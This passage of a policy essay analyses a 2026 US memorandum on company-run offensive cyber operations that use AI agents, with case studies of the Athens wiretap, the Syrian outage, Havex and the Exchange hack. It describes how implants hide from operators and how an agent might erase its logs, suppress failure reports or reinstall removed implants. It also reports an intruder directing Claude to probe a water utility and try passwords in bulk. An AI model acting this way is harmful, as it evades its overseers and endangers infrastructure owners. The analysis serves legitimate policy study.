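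In the public text, the rules for the two kinds of operation are nearly identical. Both need written approval and are subject to the same limit on harm, so the double label matters mainly because of what the directors approved. If they approved only surveillance, an agent that causes an effect has arguably exceeded its permission. A classified annex may contain further distinctions.

### Whose intention counts

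The drafters did not specify whose intention determines whether a disruption falls within the allowance. Congress also did not specify whose intention counts in its 48-hour notice rule. If an agent chose the disruptive step, the relevant intention might be that of the officials who approved the operation, the company staff who started the agent, or the agent itself.

Counting only the officials' intentions would make the allowance very wide. The officials approved surveillance and did not intend to make the server less usable, so if the agent shut down a database on purpose, the shutdown would still count as unintended. Counting the agent's intentions would avoid that result, but someone would have to find out what the agent was trying to do. The company might have a record of the reasons the agent gave as it worked. Those reasons are useful evidence, but a language model's account of its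 own behavior can be wrong.

A test based on what a competent operator would have expected the step to do would probably be more workable. The allowance would then cover a routine login that unexpectedly crashed a fragile program, but not the deliberate shutdown of a database, whatever the agent's reasons. Obama's directive came closer to this approach, although intention still mattered for classifying a whole operation. A particular step counted as collection if it was essential and inherent to collecting, and an operation went to the president if serious consequences were reasonably likely. Investigators could apply both tests without knowing why an agent acted.

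### Four steps an agent might take

The small changes an agent might make while copying the ransomware group's records make the differences between the two texts easier to see. PPD-20 is no longer in force, and it left most law-enforcement hacking to other rules, so this example applies it only to test its wording.

If the agent erases the log entry recording its own login, it causes a cyber effect under PPD-20, because it destroys information on a computer. The erasure also counts as collection, since the directive gives avoiding detection as an example of collection. The 2026 memorandum is less clear, because the erasure fits two of its definitions. It fits the definition of surveillance because it is a manipulation that helps the agent stay hidden and does not stop anyone from using the server. It also fits the definition of an effects operation because it results in the destruction of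 information. On that literal reading, almost any intruder who erased their traces would be conducting an effects operation, so the directors would presumably reject it and let the allowance for surveillance prevail. They would have more reason to hesitate if the agent wiped the whole log, which the server's administrators may need for other purposes.

Some implants begin to work only after the computer restarts. Suppose the agent restarts the server at three in the morning to load one, and the server is unavailable for two minutes. Under PPD-20, the question is whether the restart was essential. The agent has a good case if the implant could not load otherwise, and a weaker one if the server was due to restart the next day anyway. Under the memorandum, two minutes is surely a temporary disruption. But anyone who orders a restart knows that it will make the server briefly unusable. If knowingly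 causing a disruption counts as intending it, the memorandum's allowance for temporary disruption would exclude the restart and permit very little. The drafters more likely meant to exclude disruption aimed at stopping people from using a system. On that reading, a restart to load an implant would be surveillance, while a restart to interrupt the group's negotiations with a victim would not.

In one scenario, the agent discovers that a router, a device that directs traffic between networks, is sending copies of that traffic to a security company, so it permanently disables the router by overwriting its software. Surprisingly, Obama's directive could count this as collection, because it sets no time limit on the effects that collection may create, and the agent was trying to avoid detection. The best argument against calling this collection is that destroying a router is hardly inherent to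 copying files, especially if the agent could have withdrawn. Even if it was collection, the operation would have needed the president's approval if it was likely to cause significant property damage or another serious consequence. Disabling one office router might not meet that test, but disabling a router that serves a large part of a country's internet probably would.

Under the stricter memorandum, this was an effects operation because the damage was permanent rather than temporary and the agent meant to make the router unusable. If the agent had instead ruined the router by mistake while trying to install a hidden implant, the operation would again meet the definitions of both collection and effects, because its purpose was surveillance but it destroyed the router.

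**Repairing a flaw to keep rivals out.** The agent fixes the software flaw through which it entered so that other intruders cannot use it. It may do this to protect its own access, since a clumsy rival could lead technicians to inspect the server. The repair also makes the owner's machine safer from other intruders, but it falls outside PPD-20's definition of network defense, which requires the owner's consent. The repair is an effect because it changes software. Whether it is also part of collection depends on how strictly one reads "essential", since the agent could usually have copied the records without it.

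Under the memorandum, the repair looks like manipulation that is not intended to harm usability. The word "temporary" seems to apply only to disruption, so it should not matter that the repair is permanent. But the agent must still show that the repair was essential to surveillance, and the effects definition covers manipulation whether it helps or harms the owner. The repair could also shut out another American agency that was using the same flaw. The memorandum requires the program to check for such conflicts, and Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology worried at the panel about a company ruining a Justice Department investigation just before an indictment. The directors cannot do this check for a repair that the agent decides on halfway through an operation they have already approved.

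### Limits on the companies

The memorandum requires the directors to review every proposed operation and give the company written approval and direction before it acts. The directors cannot review each of an agent's steps in advance. They could approve a broad set of possible steps, which would make their approval less meaningful, or a narrow set, which would often require the agent to stop and request further approval.

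The directors may not approve an operation that results in "Critical Outcomes". An action counts as one if it is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or armed attack under international law. The threshold is much higher than Obama's "significant consequences", which also covered property, the economy, retaliation and foreign policy. If the ransomware group's server belonged to a hosting company and the agent took a thousand other customers offline for a week, that would probably not be a Critical Outcome. It could be one if a hospital depended on the server. Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum does not make clear whether a more senior official could approve an operation above the threshold.

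Companies must immediately notify the National Coordination Center if they come to reasonably believe that an approved operation "may" have a Critical Outcome. "May" is a lower bar than the "likely" in the definition, so the warning should come early. The clause does not itself require the company to stop the operation.

If a company discovers that its activity has exceeded the "parameters and restrictions" of the approved operation, it has a separate duty to stop, carry out minimization procedures and immediately notify the center, which informs the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples all concern Americans or computers in the United States, such as unintentionally targeting a US citizen. But these are only examples, so crashing a foreign server outside the approved plan should also count.

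This duty would do little for the server's owner. In American surveillance law, minimization normally means limiting what the government keeps and shares about Americans, and the memorandum does not require anyone to repair the server or warn its owner. An immediate stop can make matters worse, because an agent that halts halfway through rewriting a router's software may leave the router unable to start. The duty, like the reporting duties to Congress, also begins only when someone notices the problem.

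Companies have financial reasons to watch their AI agents closely. The departments may require a bond of at least $1 million, which a company would lose by breaking its contract. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026) warns that AI agents make it more likely that a company will exceed its approved parameters and lose the bond or face a lawsuit. The same penalty could also tempt a company to decide that a doubtful step was within its parameters.

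Legal protection also depends on staying within the approval. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, exempts lawfully authorized activity by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Cooper and Chertoff write that no court has directly decided whether the exemption covers a company working for those agencies. They add that an agent that bypasses its limits or human oversight "would, by definition, operate outside government supervision", which could leave the company liable. They also cite the recent Supreme Court decision *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.*, under which contractors cannot claim the government's immunity for conduct it did not specifically order or authorize.

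The panel took the even stricter view that companies are protected only if they follow the government's directions with no discretion. An agent that chooses its own steps constantly exercises discretion, which is largely why a company would want one. Even if the agent obeys its orders, the company could be liable for an approved operation's unintended effects on third parties, a question that the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime* treats as open.

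### The missing procedures

Most of these limits are instructions for procedures that the two directors had to write within 60 days, by 11 October 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* that the Justice Department was still working through the rules in September. Four days after the deadline, the administration was still putting the program's leaders in place and had not settled how to pay or protect the companies, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*. If those leaders included the two directors, the procedures were probably late.

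No public version of the procedures seems to have appeared by early December. The directors may have finished them and kept them secret, since parts must follow the classified annex. The memorandum forbids the directors to approve any operation that does not comply with the procedures, so no company should be able to begin until the procedures exist. The directors must also report on the program's progress by 8 February 2027, but only to two White House officials.

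## Athens, 2004 to 2005: a software update that exposed a wiretap

An accident happened in Athens almost eight years before Obama signed his directive, which would still have counted it as collection. In August 2004, days before the Olympic Games opened, intruders hid software in the telephone exchanges of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator. They used it to copy the calls of the prime minister and about a hundred other people. Nobody at the company noticed for more than five months. Then the intruders updated their software, and some text messages stopped arriving.

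### How the wiretap worked

*The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the operation from technical documents, interviews and hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee. Vodafone's exchanges, the computers that connect callers, came from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. Like most modern exchanges, they had built-in wiretapping for the police. One component copies a call and sends the copy to a police line. A separate management program, which Ericsson sold as an option, lets the operator's staff enter the details of a warrant. Both keep a list of taps, so an auditor who finds a tap on the component's list with no matching warrant in the program's list knows that something is wrong.

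Vodafone had not bought the management program, but an upgrade in early 2003 installed the copying component in its exchanges. The exchanges could therefore tap calls, but Vodafone had no list of warrants to check the taps against.

The intruders switched on the wiretap by patching the exchange's software while it ran. Ericsson had designed the exchanges to accept patches without restarting, because a restart would cut off calls, lose text messages and block calls to the emergency services. The software consisted of about 1,760 blocks, each with a small spare area for corrections. To change what a block does, a technician puts new code in the spare area and replaces one of the block's instructions with one that sends the program to that code. The intruders did this in 29 blocks. The exchange then sent a copy of every tapped call to one of 14 prepaid mobile phones, which investigators later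 called shadow phones.

Much of the implant's code hid the rest. It kept the tapped numbers in memory that the exchange did not track, and it left the wiretapping processes off the list shown to technicians. An intruder who typed an ordinary command followed by six spaces could turn off both the command log and the alarm that should sound when the log is disabled. Prevelakis and Spinellis also suspect that the implant falsified the checksums, which technicians use to confirm that nobody has altered a block.

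The Greek regulator for communications privacy, known as ADAE, counted 106 tapped numbers. They included those of Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, the mayor of Athens, and some activists and journalists. ADAE estimated that the system could have handled around 4,000 subscribers, according to Smith (2006) in *Vodafone's 'tappers' named*.

### The update of 24 January

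The intruders put their software into three exchanges between 4 and 10 August 2004. In late October they added a fourth but did not use it to monitor anyone. On the evening of 24 January 2005 they updated the software and began setting up two test numbers on the fourth exchange. Errors appeared within seconds, and text messages from another operator's customers went undelivered.

Accounts of the scale differ. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) puts the loss at hundreds of messages. The Greek-Australian newspaper Neos Kosmos, reprinting an investigation by the Athens daily *Kathimerini*, reports that thousands of subscribers had called to complain by the next morning. The exchange stopped logging the errors on 25 January, so the fault was probably brief. A week later, a shadow phone forwarded a call, and the phone that received it then sent itself a text message. This looks like a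 test of whether text messages worked again, though it could have had another purpose.

The undelivered messages triggered an automatic failure report. Vodafone thought the fault odd but fairly harmless and asked Ericsson to diagnose it. Ericsson's engineers started with the snapshots each exchange regularly takes of its memory. The implant could hide its presence from a technician typing commands, but the snapshots still contained it. The engineers found two areas of memory full of telephone numbers, then the programs that used them, and reconstructed the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code. On 4 March Ericsson told Vodafone that someone had planted unauthorized software in its network.

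An exchange that was not yet producing intelligence exposed the intrusion into three others that were. No security system caught the intruders. *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) points out that the logs that matter in such a case are not necessarily kept for security purposes.

### Why keeping access can break a system

The intruders were experts in an obscure kind of software, and their implant had run for months without a known failure of service, but they still broke something when they changed it. One reason is that an intruder usually has to make changes on a live system, without the owner's test environment. A manufacturer can try a patch on a spare exchange first. A well-funded intelligence service could buy an exchange too, but it would struggle to reproduce Vodafone's exact settings and the traffic arriving from other companies' networks. The messages that failed in Athens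 came from another operator, and a laboratory copy might leave out that kind of traffic.

The owner also keeps changing the system without knowing that the intruder's code is there. If an implant falsifies the checksums, technicians install each patch on software that differs from what their screens show. The patch might overwrite one of the intruder's instructions while the rest of the implant keeps running. Or the implant might keep diverting the program away from the code that the patch was supposed to correct.

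On 11 February 2005, while Ericsson was still looking for the cause of the lost messages, Vodafone upgraded the software on one of the tapped exchanges. The upgrade destroyed the implant, apparently without disturbing anyone's calls. A Windows update to Belgacom's mail server seems to have caused more disruption. An intruder can rarely predict whether an update will disrupt the system. Holding back the owner's update would avoid the conflict for a while, but it requires another change to the system and leaves it without security fixes.

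Extra load can also reveal an implant. Costas Tsalikidis, who ran network planning at Vodafone Greece, wrote in his notebook in late 2004 that certain antennas were overloaded, and headed one entry "Fever". His brother told The Intercept that these antennas served the wiretap. This evidence is weaker than the failure report because it relies on a relative's reading of a private notebook, but a system that copies calls to a few phones in one district would increase the load on the antennas there.

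### The fine and the inquiries

Vodafone's technicians isolated the implant on 7 March, and the next day the company's chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. He later said that the company had to react immediately. The removal stopped the spying, but it almost certainly alerted the intruders, and the police lost their chance to locate the shadow phones while they were in use. Routine procedures destroyed more evidence. The exchanges kept their command logs for only five days, to leave space for billing data. In July, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that controlled access to the exchanges and wiped their logs. It also destroyed the visitors' book covering the January update after the usual six months, although the last person to enter the exchange before the messages failed had reportedly worn a visitor's badge.

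ADAE did not begin its own inspection until 2 February 2006, the day the government made the affair public. It inspected Vodafone 13 times and Ericsson's Greek company seven times, and issued three sets of findings. In December it fined Vodafone €76 million. Its 2006 annual report, *Έκθεση Πεπραγμένων Έτους 2006*, breaks down the fine, which included €53 million for the tapped numbers, at €500,000 each, and €15 million for obstructing ADAE's work. Another €1.5 million was for Vodafone's handling of alarms in the exchanges, and €1.5 million was for switching off the illegal software.

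None of the fine was for the lost text messages. ADAE, whose job was to protect the privacy of communications, treated the fault as a warning that Vodafone had missed. The digital-rights group EDRi reported that Vodafone called the decision groundless and planned to contest it at the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court.

Who planted the software was much harder to establish. According to Smith's article, ADAE's report in June 2006 accused five senior Vodafone technicians of installing it. Prevelakis and Spinellis, writing a year later, found no conclusive evidence of inside help and thought the intruders could have worked remotely. Prosecutors opened a criminal case in February 2006, but in *Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece*, the European Court of Human Rights noted that the inquiry's conclusions were not apparent from the material before it.

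That case concerned the death of the engineer Tsalikidis, whose family found him hanged at home on 9 March 2005, the day after Koronias ordered the removal. The authorities treated the death as suicide, which the family has never accepted. In 2017 the court held unanimously that Greece had not investigated properly and awarded the relatives €50,000 (Associated Press, 2017). Greek prosecutors then reopened the case and, according to the Greek news site The Press Project, concluded that it was murder. Nobody has established what part, if any, Tsalikidis played in the wiretap.

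### How firm is the evidence against the United States?

The best evidence is the shadow phones. Investigators traced four of them to a shop in Piraeus, the port of Athens. One later carried a SIM card registered to the US embassy, and The Intercept reports more than 40 calls between that phone and embassy numbers, including those of the Marine guard and the FBI office. In February 2015 a Greek magistrate issued an arrest warrant for William Basil, a CIA officer who had served at the embassy, on charges that included espionage. The warrant relied on evidence that Basil's wife had bought the phones. Neos Kosmos attributes this evidence to the shop's manager, but The Intercept quotes the manager as saying only that Basil's wife was "known" there.

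Documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden add some support. According to one, NSA hackers "performed CNE [computer network exploitation] operations against Greek communications providers" in preparation for the Games. This shows that the NSA was breaking into Greek telephone companies that year, but the quoted passage doesn't mention Vodafone or the prime minister.

A former senior US intelligence official gave The Intercept a fuller account. The official said the Greek government secretly let the NSA install the wiretap to watch for terrorists during the Games, and the NSA promised to turn it off afterwards. According to the official, the NSA turned it off but left the software in place, and later turned it back on without telling the ambassador or the CIA's chief of station. The dates fit reasonably well, since the intruders removed some of the software on 28 September,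 after the Paralympics, and planted more within a week. But the account of the broken promise depends largely on this one anonymous official. The NSA and the CIA declined to comment.

The evidence linking the phones to the embassy is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence that Greece gave permission is much weaker. If Greece did give permission as described, the update that broke the text messages was maintenance on a wiretap that should have been removed months earlier. "Once you have access, you have access," another former NSA official said, laughing, when asked why the software stayed.

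Greece's response to the United States was mild. Within weeks of the discovery, Karamanlis's closest aides were convinced that American intelligence was responsible, according to The Intercept. One wanted to cover up the wiretap. Karamanlis refused, fearing what would happen if it became public ten years later, but the government kept its inquiry secret for 11 months. When ministers held a press conference, they showed that the shadow phones had used four antennas in central Athens, in an area that included the US embassy, and left the public to draw its own conclusion. The foreign minister then moved a lunch with the US ambassador to a prominent hotel, where people could see that the two countries were still friends.

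### What an agent would change

Judging by the published timelines, the intruders in Athens changed their software only a handful of times in six months. An AI collection agent could change its implants on every exchange whenever it saw a reason to.

An agent could sometimes spare the owner trouble. If it had been watching the error log on 24 January, it could have withdrawn the update seconds after the first message failed. Investigators later managed to run the intruders' code in a simulation, so an agent might also have caught the fault that way before touching a live exchange.

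But an agent that can repair its implant so easily will probably change the system more often. When Vodafone's upgrade removed the implant in February, the timeline shows no attempt to reinstall it. An agent told to keep its access might well have tried immediately, on a version of the exchange software that the implant wasn't written for. After the failure report, the agent might also have suppressed the next one, leaving customers without their messages for longer.

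An order only to "keep the access" seems to permit all of this. A narrower order must specify whether the agent may patch running code or only add a login, whether it may reinstall an implant that the owner's upgrade has removed, and whether it may ever interfere with an alarm. It must also set a date by which the agent has to leave.

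## Syria, 2012, and Havex, 2014: spying tools that crashed equipment

The wiretap in Athens ran for months before a change to it broke anything. An operation can also cause disruption much earlier, while the intruder is still getting in or finding out what is on the network. The most famous example is the outage that cut Syria off from the internet in November 2012, although it may have had nothing to do with spying.

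### Two days without the internet

On 29 November 2012, in the second year of Syria's civil war, almost the whole country lost its internet connection in about two minutes. Networks find each other through routes, which are notices each network sends its neighbours about the addresses it can reach. Prince (2012), in *How Syria Turned Off the Internet*, traced the outage for Cloudflare, an American company that delivers traffic for many websites. Foreign carriers' routes to Syria began to disappear at 10:26 UTC, and the last important ones, through Turk Telekom, disappeared at 10:28. After that, Cloudflare received no requests from Syria.

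King and Dainotti (2012) note in *Syria disappears from the Internet* that five blocks of Syrian addresses lasted longer than the rest, staying reachable through another carrier for several hours before disappearing by midnight. They measured the outage by watching a large range of unused internet addresses. Malware-infected computers constantly send junk traffic to random addresses, so this range normally receives some from every country. For 48 hours, almost none came from Syria. Traffic began to recover just after 14:00 UTC on 1 December, and Cloudflare confirmed a partial return at 14:32, about 52 hours after the outage began.

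Syria's information minister said terrorists had attacked the cables and denied that the outage was nationwide, while state television blamed a technical failure. The US State Department condemned the outage as the regime's assault on Syrians' ability to communicate.

### What Snowden heard

Almost two years later, Edward Snowden gave James Bamford of *Wired* a different explanation, which Schneier on Security's *New Snowden Interview in Wired* (2014) reproduces. Snowden said an intelligence officer had told him that NSA hackers tried in 2012 to remotely install an exploit on a core router at a major Syrian internet provider. This would have given the NSA access to email and other traffic from much of the country. Instead, by this account, the attempt disabled the router and cut Syria off from the internet.

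This account rests on one person's report of what a colleague said. The NSA declined to comment on the operations Snowden described, according to Business Insider, and no document confirming the story seems to have come out. The story also gives only a year, and emptywheel's *NSA's Plans to Excuse Their Hacker Fuck-Ups* (2014) points out that linking it to the November outage is an assumption. That assumption is reasonable because few failures cut off an entire country, but Cloudflare had recorded two shorter outages in Syria that same week. In one of them, on 27 November, Syrian traffic fell to 0.2 percent of normal for 15 minutes.

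### The rival explanations

Prince thought the Syrian government was responsible. Four cables connected Syria to the outside world, three undersea and one overland through Turkey, and it seemed unlikely that anyone had cut all four at once. The routes had also disappeared in an orderly way, which suggested that someone had changed the settings on a few routers belonging to the state telephone company. Rob Faris of Harvard's Berkman Center, quoted in Harvard Blogs' *How Was Syria's Internet Shut Down?* (2012), also thought the authorities had most likely altered the routing tables.

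The government certainly knew how to shut down the internet. It had ordered a shutdown in June 2011, and it ordered several more in 2016 to stop students cheating in exams. But the disappearance of routes is weak evidence that it ordered this outage. When a router or its cable fails, neighbouring networks stop receiving its messages and drop its routes, usually within seconds or minutes. Madory (2025), in *Keeping Syria connected during war*, recalls that analysts at Renesys, a firm that measured the outage, could not tell from the data whether it was deliberate.

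Some details make it slightly less likely that the government caused the 2012 outage. The 2011 shutdown took about half an hour and removed 40 of Syria's 59 networks, leaving the government and important industries online, whereas the 2012 outage disconnected almost everyone. In the exam shutdowns, engineers withdrew Syria's routes, which blocked incoming traffic but still let Syrian computers send traffic out. King and Dainotti's method needed only outgoing traffic, yet they received just six packets (small units of data) during the whole 2012 blackout. Something had evidently stopped traffic in both directions, as a failed router or cable would. The government could also have done this by switching off the links.

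Madory later asked a senior engineer at Syria Telecom about the outage. The engineer, identified by the pseudonym Mahmoud, remembered dealing with it and said that the country had already lost its backup circuits, so all its traffic depended on a single 400-kilometre route from Damascus through Homs to the coast at Tartous. On 29 November a link on that route lost power. The foreign circuits also all ended in one building in Damascus, so several cables gave much less protection than Prince had supposed.

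Mahmoud's explanation is probably the best available. It comes from someone who worked on the network, and it explains why several connections failed at once. But Mahmoud is a single witness, speaking years afterwards, and by the following summer was living in Aleppo, far from the route that failed. If Mahmoud is right about the power, Snowden's colleague was either wrong about the cause or talking about a different failure.

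### If the story were true

An accident like the one Snowden described is plausible. An intruder who wants to copy a router's traffic may have to alter the router's software while it is running. If the altered software fails to start, the intruder loses access and cannot send a correction over the network, so someone has to go and repair or replace the router.

Obama's directive, signed the month before the outage, would have treated the attempt as collection, though perhaps collection that needed the president's approval. Whether such an outage would also breach Syria's sovereignty is a question of international law. Regardless, it would have been politically awkward, because the State Department would have condemned Syria's rulers for something the NSA had done.

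### Havex

The technical evidence is much firmer for Havex, a spying program that investigators found in 2014 on the networks of companies that use industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in factories and power stations. CISA's *ICS Focused Malware* (2014), an advisory from ICS-CERT, then the US government team for threats to such systems, reports that the intruders spread Havex through emails and compromised websites. They also hid it in software installers on the websites of at least three suppliers of industrial control systems, so that some customers would install it themselves.

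Once Havex was on a computer, its controllers could send it an extra program that searched the surrounding network for servers using OPC, a standard that lets industrial equipment and software from different manufacturers exchange data. A control-room display, for instance, may get its temperature readings through an OPC server. The program recorded each server's manufacturer, version and running state, and could list the data points it offered. In a sample run that ICS-CERT published, the program found three computers and two OPC servers in 28 seconds.

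ICS-CERT found nothing in the program that could control the connected equipment or change its settings. But in its tests, the survey "caused multiple common OPC platforms to intermittently crash". Any application that relied on those platforms could have stopped receiving data.

ICS-CERT did not name the products or say how often they crashed, and there seems to be no public report of a plant that stopped because of Havex. The tests therefore show that Havex could cause an accident, but not that it did. The crashes were intermittent, which makes them easy to miss in testing. For example, if each run of a survey had an independent 5 percent chance of crashing a server, a tester who ran it five times would see no crash about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵).

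The crashes were probably unintentional. Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Updates Havex Alert* (2014) said that nobody would expect the program's makers to have designed it to cause crashes, and that a crashing server might alert a company to the intruders. Failed text messages had similarly exposed the Athens wiretap.

The people behind Havex may have wanted more than information. The US government attributes Havex to the Russian state, and in an August 2021 indictment, prosecutors accused three officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, of hacking energy companies around the world. E&E News' *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* reports that, according to the Justice Department, the campaign put malware on 17,000 devices between 2012 and 2014, including controllers at power companies. The indictment, quoted in Lawfare's *Justice Department Charges Four Russian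 Nationals for Global Hacking Campaign*, says this access could let Russia damage the systems "at a future time of its choosing". If so, Havex was used both to spy and to prepare for possible sabotage, and crashing equipment early would have helped with neither.

### Scans that stopped machines

Havex sent fairly detailed queries to industrial servers, but much simpler messages have also disrupted equipment. Technicians routinely list the machines on a network with a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address in a range to see which ones answer. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a sweep of a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms. One arm, whose controller had been on standby, swung around 180 degrees. In another case, an inventory sweep at a chip factory froze a system that controlled production,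 ruining $50,000 worth of wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips.

The third accident happened at a natural gas utility, which had hired consultants to test the security of its office network. The consultants carelessly moved into a part of the network that connected directly to the control system. The control system locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

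NIST took these three stories from *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. Duggan describes each in a few lines, without dates or company names, so they are hard to check. Duggan adds that a person was in the room with the robotic arm, luckily out of its reach.

NIST's guide also describes a better-documented failure at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in August 2006, which involved no intruder or scan. Two water pumps failed because their controllers had stopped responding, and the operators had to shut down a reactor by hand. Later tests showed that the controllers crashed when their network carried too much traffic. The plant had installed duplicate controllers in case one failed, but had connected both to the same network.

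Restarts can be as dangerous as scans. In 2008 someone installed an update on one Windows computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control system. Safety systems incorrectly registered the missing data as a drop in the water that cools the fuel, and shut the plant down for 48 hours. An intruder who restarts a computer to load an implant could cause the same kind of failure, and would probably know less than the plant's staff about what depended on that computer.

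### Why the equipment fails

Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades. Duggan explains that its processors are usually generations behind those in office computers, and its networks are often slow, so a scan can overwhelm either. Its software may also be poorly written. A controller that receives the same few kinds of message every day can run for years with a serious fault that shows up only when a scan sends it something unusual.

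Testing on a copy has the same limits here as it did for the telephone exchanges in Athens. Someone preparing to survey a factory can buy a common OPC server to test on, but the factory may run an older version with hundreds of machines attached. Similarly, a laboratory can hardly send a whole country's traffic through a core router.

Some of the worst consequences come from dependence on a single device or connection. Syria's four cables shared something that could fail, as did the duplicate controllers at Browns Ferry, so neither set was as safe a backup as it appeared. An OPC server can be a similar shared point of failure in a factory, because many applications may get their data from it.

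### What a planner could have known

If the NSA did try to alter a core router in Syria, its planners might not have known how likely the router was to fail, but they could have known roughly what would happen if it did. Within hours of the outage, Prince worked out from outside the country that one state company provided all of Syria's internet access and probably ran only a few routers at its edge. The loss of the backup circuits would have been harder to discover, but even without knowing about it, a careful planner would have considered the possibility of a national outage.

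The makers of Havex had less excuse for the crashes. ICS-CERT found them by testing the survey program on common products, and reported them two days after its first public alert about the malware. A government that could plant malicious installers on suppliers' websites could surely have obtained some of the same products and tested them. Its testers may have missed an intermittent fault, or the people in charge may have known about it and gone ahead.

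The danger of scanning had been public since at least 2005. Duggan advised testers not to send anything new to a working control system. They could instead consult the network's existing records, listen to existing traffic, trace the wires by hand, or scan a duplicate. An intruder can use some of these methods, and listening is also harder to detect. But Duggan also wanted the operators to know that a test was happening and to have people ready to run the system by hand, which a spy can't arrange. The same scan is therefore more dangerous in a secret operation than in an authorized test, even if the spy is as skilled as the tester.

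### What an agent would have to recognise

A collection agent surveying an unfamiliar network has to identify a device before it can know whether the device is fragile. The usual way to identify a device is to send it messages, which may crash it. The agent would therefore need to look first for clues it can find without messaging the device, such as a manufacturer's name in a document or a pattern in the existing traffic, and to treat any unidentified device as fragile.

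Current models can pick up such clues. In January 2026 an unknown intruder broke into the office network of a water utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico, then told Anthropic's Claude to gather intelligence there. Claude found a server that linked the office network to industrial equipment. *AI in the Breach*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, says Claude recognised the server's importance without the intruder giving it any industrial context. Claude then researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them in bulk. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder reached the industrial systems.

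Claude identified the server correctly, but treated its connection to the equipment as a reason to try to get in. An access-only tasking might not have prevented this, because guessing a password is a way to gain access. A safer agent would have stopped and asked its controllers when it discovered the connection.

An agent that can reach a controller may also not understand it. In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on five families of language models network access to real industrial controllers connected to simulated machinery. The agents received a description of the process but had to work out how to communicate with the controller and what its stored values meant. In 98 of 240 runs, the agent never obtained a valid reading. In another 62, it changed a value that the controller used to run the process but did not achieve its goal.

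Zhou and colleagues told the agents to cause harm, so these runs measure what agents can do, not how often they cause accidents. They still suggest what a collection agent might do on equipment it doesn't understand. Repeated failed attempts to read an old controller could overload it. An agent that changed a value to find out what the value controlled might affect the machinery even if it learned nothing. After changing a relevant value, the agents reached the harmful goal 64 percent of the time when they could see more of the process, compared with 44 percent when they saw less. A collection agent could use that fuller view to notice that it was causing trouble, but an intruder in an office network may have no view of the machinery.

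Most tests of hacking ability give an agent little reason to be careful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs some of its tests of AI models on simulated networks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that these networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent could do well on them and still be far too noisy for a fragile network.

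An agent would also have to decide what to do when a device stops answering after a scan. The device may have left the network, begun to block the agent, or crashed. An ordinary program might try again, which is a bad idea if the first message caused the crash. The agent should at least stop sending messages to that device and to others of the same model, and tell its controllers what happened. If the device is a core router like the one in Snowden's story, the agent might be unable to report the crash, because its own connection could run through that router.

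## Microsoft Exchange, 2021: mass spying and the diplomatic response

The Athens wiretap came to light because the intruders' software failed. Software that works as intended can also lead to disruption if someone else finds it and uses it. Hackers created this danger in early 2021 when they broke into tens of thousands of servers running Microsoft Exchange, email software that many organisations operate on their own machines. They broke in to read email, and they left a way to get back in. The United States and several allies later blamed the Chinese state.

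### From chosen targets to every server in reach

The hackers used four flaws that Microsoft had not yet repaired. *A Basic Timeline of the Exchange Mass-Hack*, published by the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2021), dates the earliest known attacks to 3 January. For almost eight weeks the intruders, a group that Microsoft named Hafnium, attacked selected targets. According to Microsoft, these included infectious disease researchers, law firms, defence contractors and think tanks.

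DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security company, had warned Microsoft on 5 January. On 18 February, Microsoft told DEVCORE that it planned to release patches on 9 March. On 26 and 27 February, the attackers began scanning the whole internet for Exchange servers and rapidly breaking into them. Microsoft moved the release up to 2 March, but by the next day the attackers were breaking into thousands more servers every hour.

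Alperovitch and Ward (2021), in *How Should the U.S. Respond to the SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Hacks?*, write that China had learned of Microsoft's plan to release patches, and they explain the rush as a reaction to it. Once an organisation installed the patches, hackers could no longer use the flaws to get in, so they compromised every server they could and put off deciding which ones mattered. The dates are consistent with a leak, and Microsoft did investigate how attackers came to use an exploit that DEVCORE had shared with it, but the source of any leak doesn't seem to be publicly known.

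Hafnium was not the only group using the flaws. *Exchange servers under siege* (2021), by the Slovak security company ESET, identified more than ten groups, all but one of them spying groups, that had probably used the flaws by 10 March. Several had started before Microsoft released the fixes. It is therefore hard to say how much of the mass break-in resulted from one team's decision.

In April 2026 Italy extradited Xu Zewei, a Chinese contractor, to the United States, where prosecutors accuse him of taking part in the campaign. The Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy* alleges that officers of China's Ministry of State Security (MSS) directed Xu's hacking. Around 28 February 2021, in the middle of the rush, Xu allegedly reported successful break-ins to one officer, who told him to get a list of others from a second officer. Xu and others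 also allegedly searched mailboxes stolen from a law firm for terms such as "Chinese sources" and "MSS". The Record reported that Xu denies working for Chinese government hackers and says his arrest was a case of mistaken identity.

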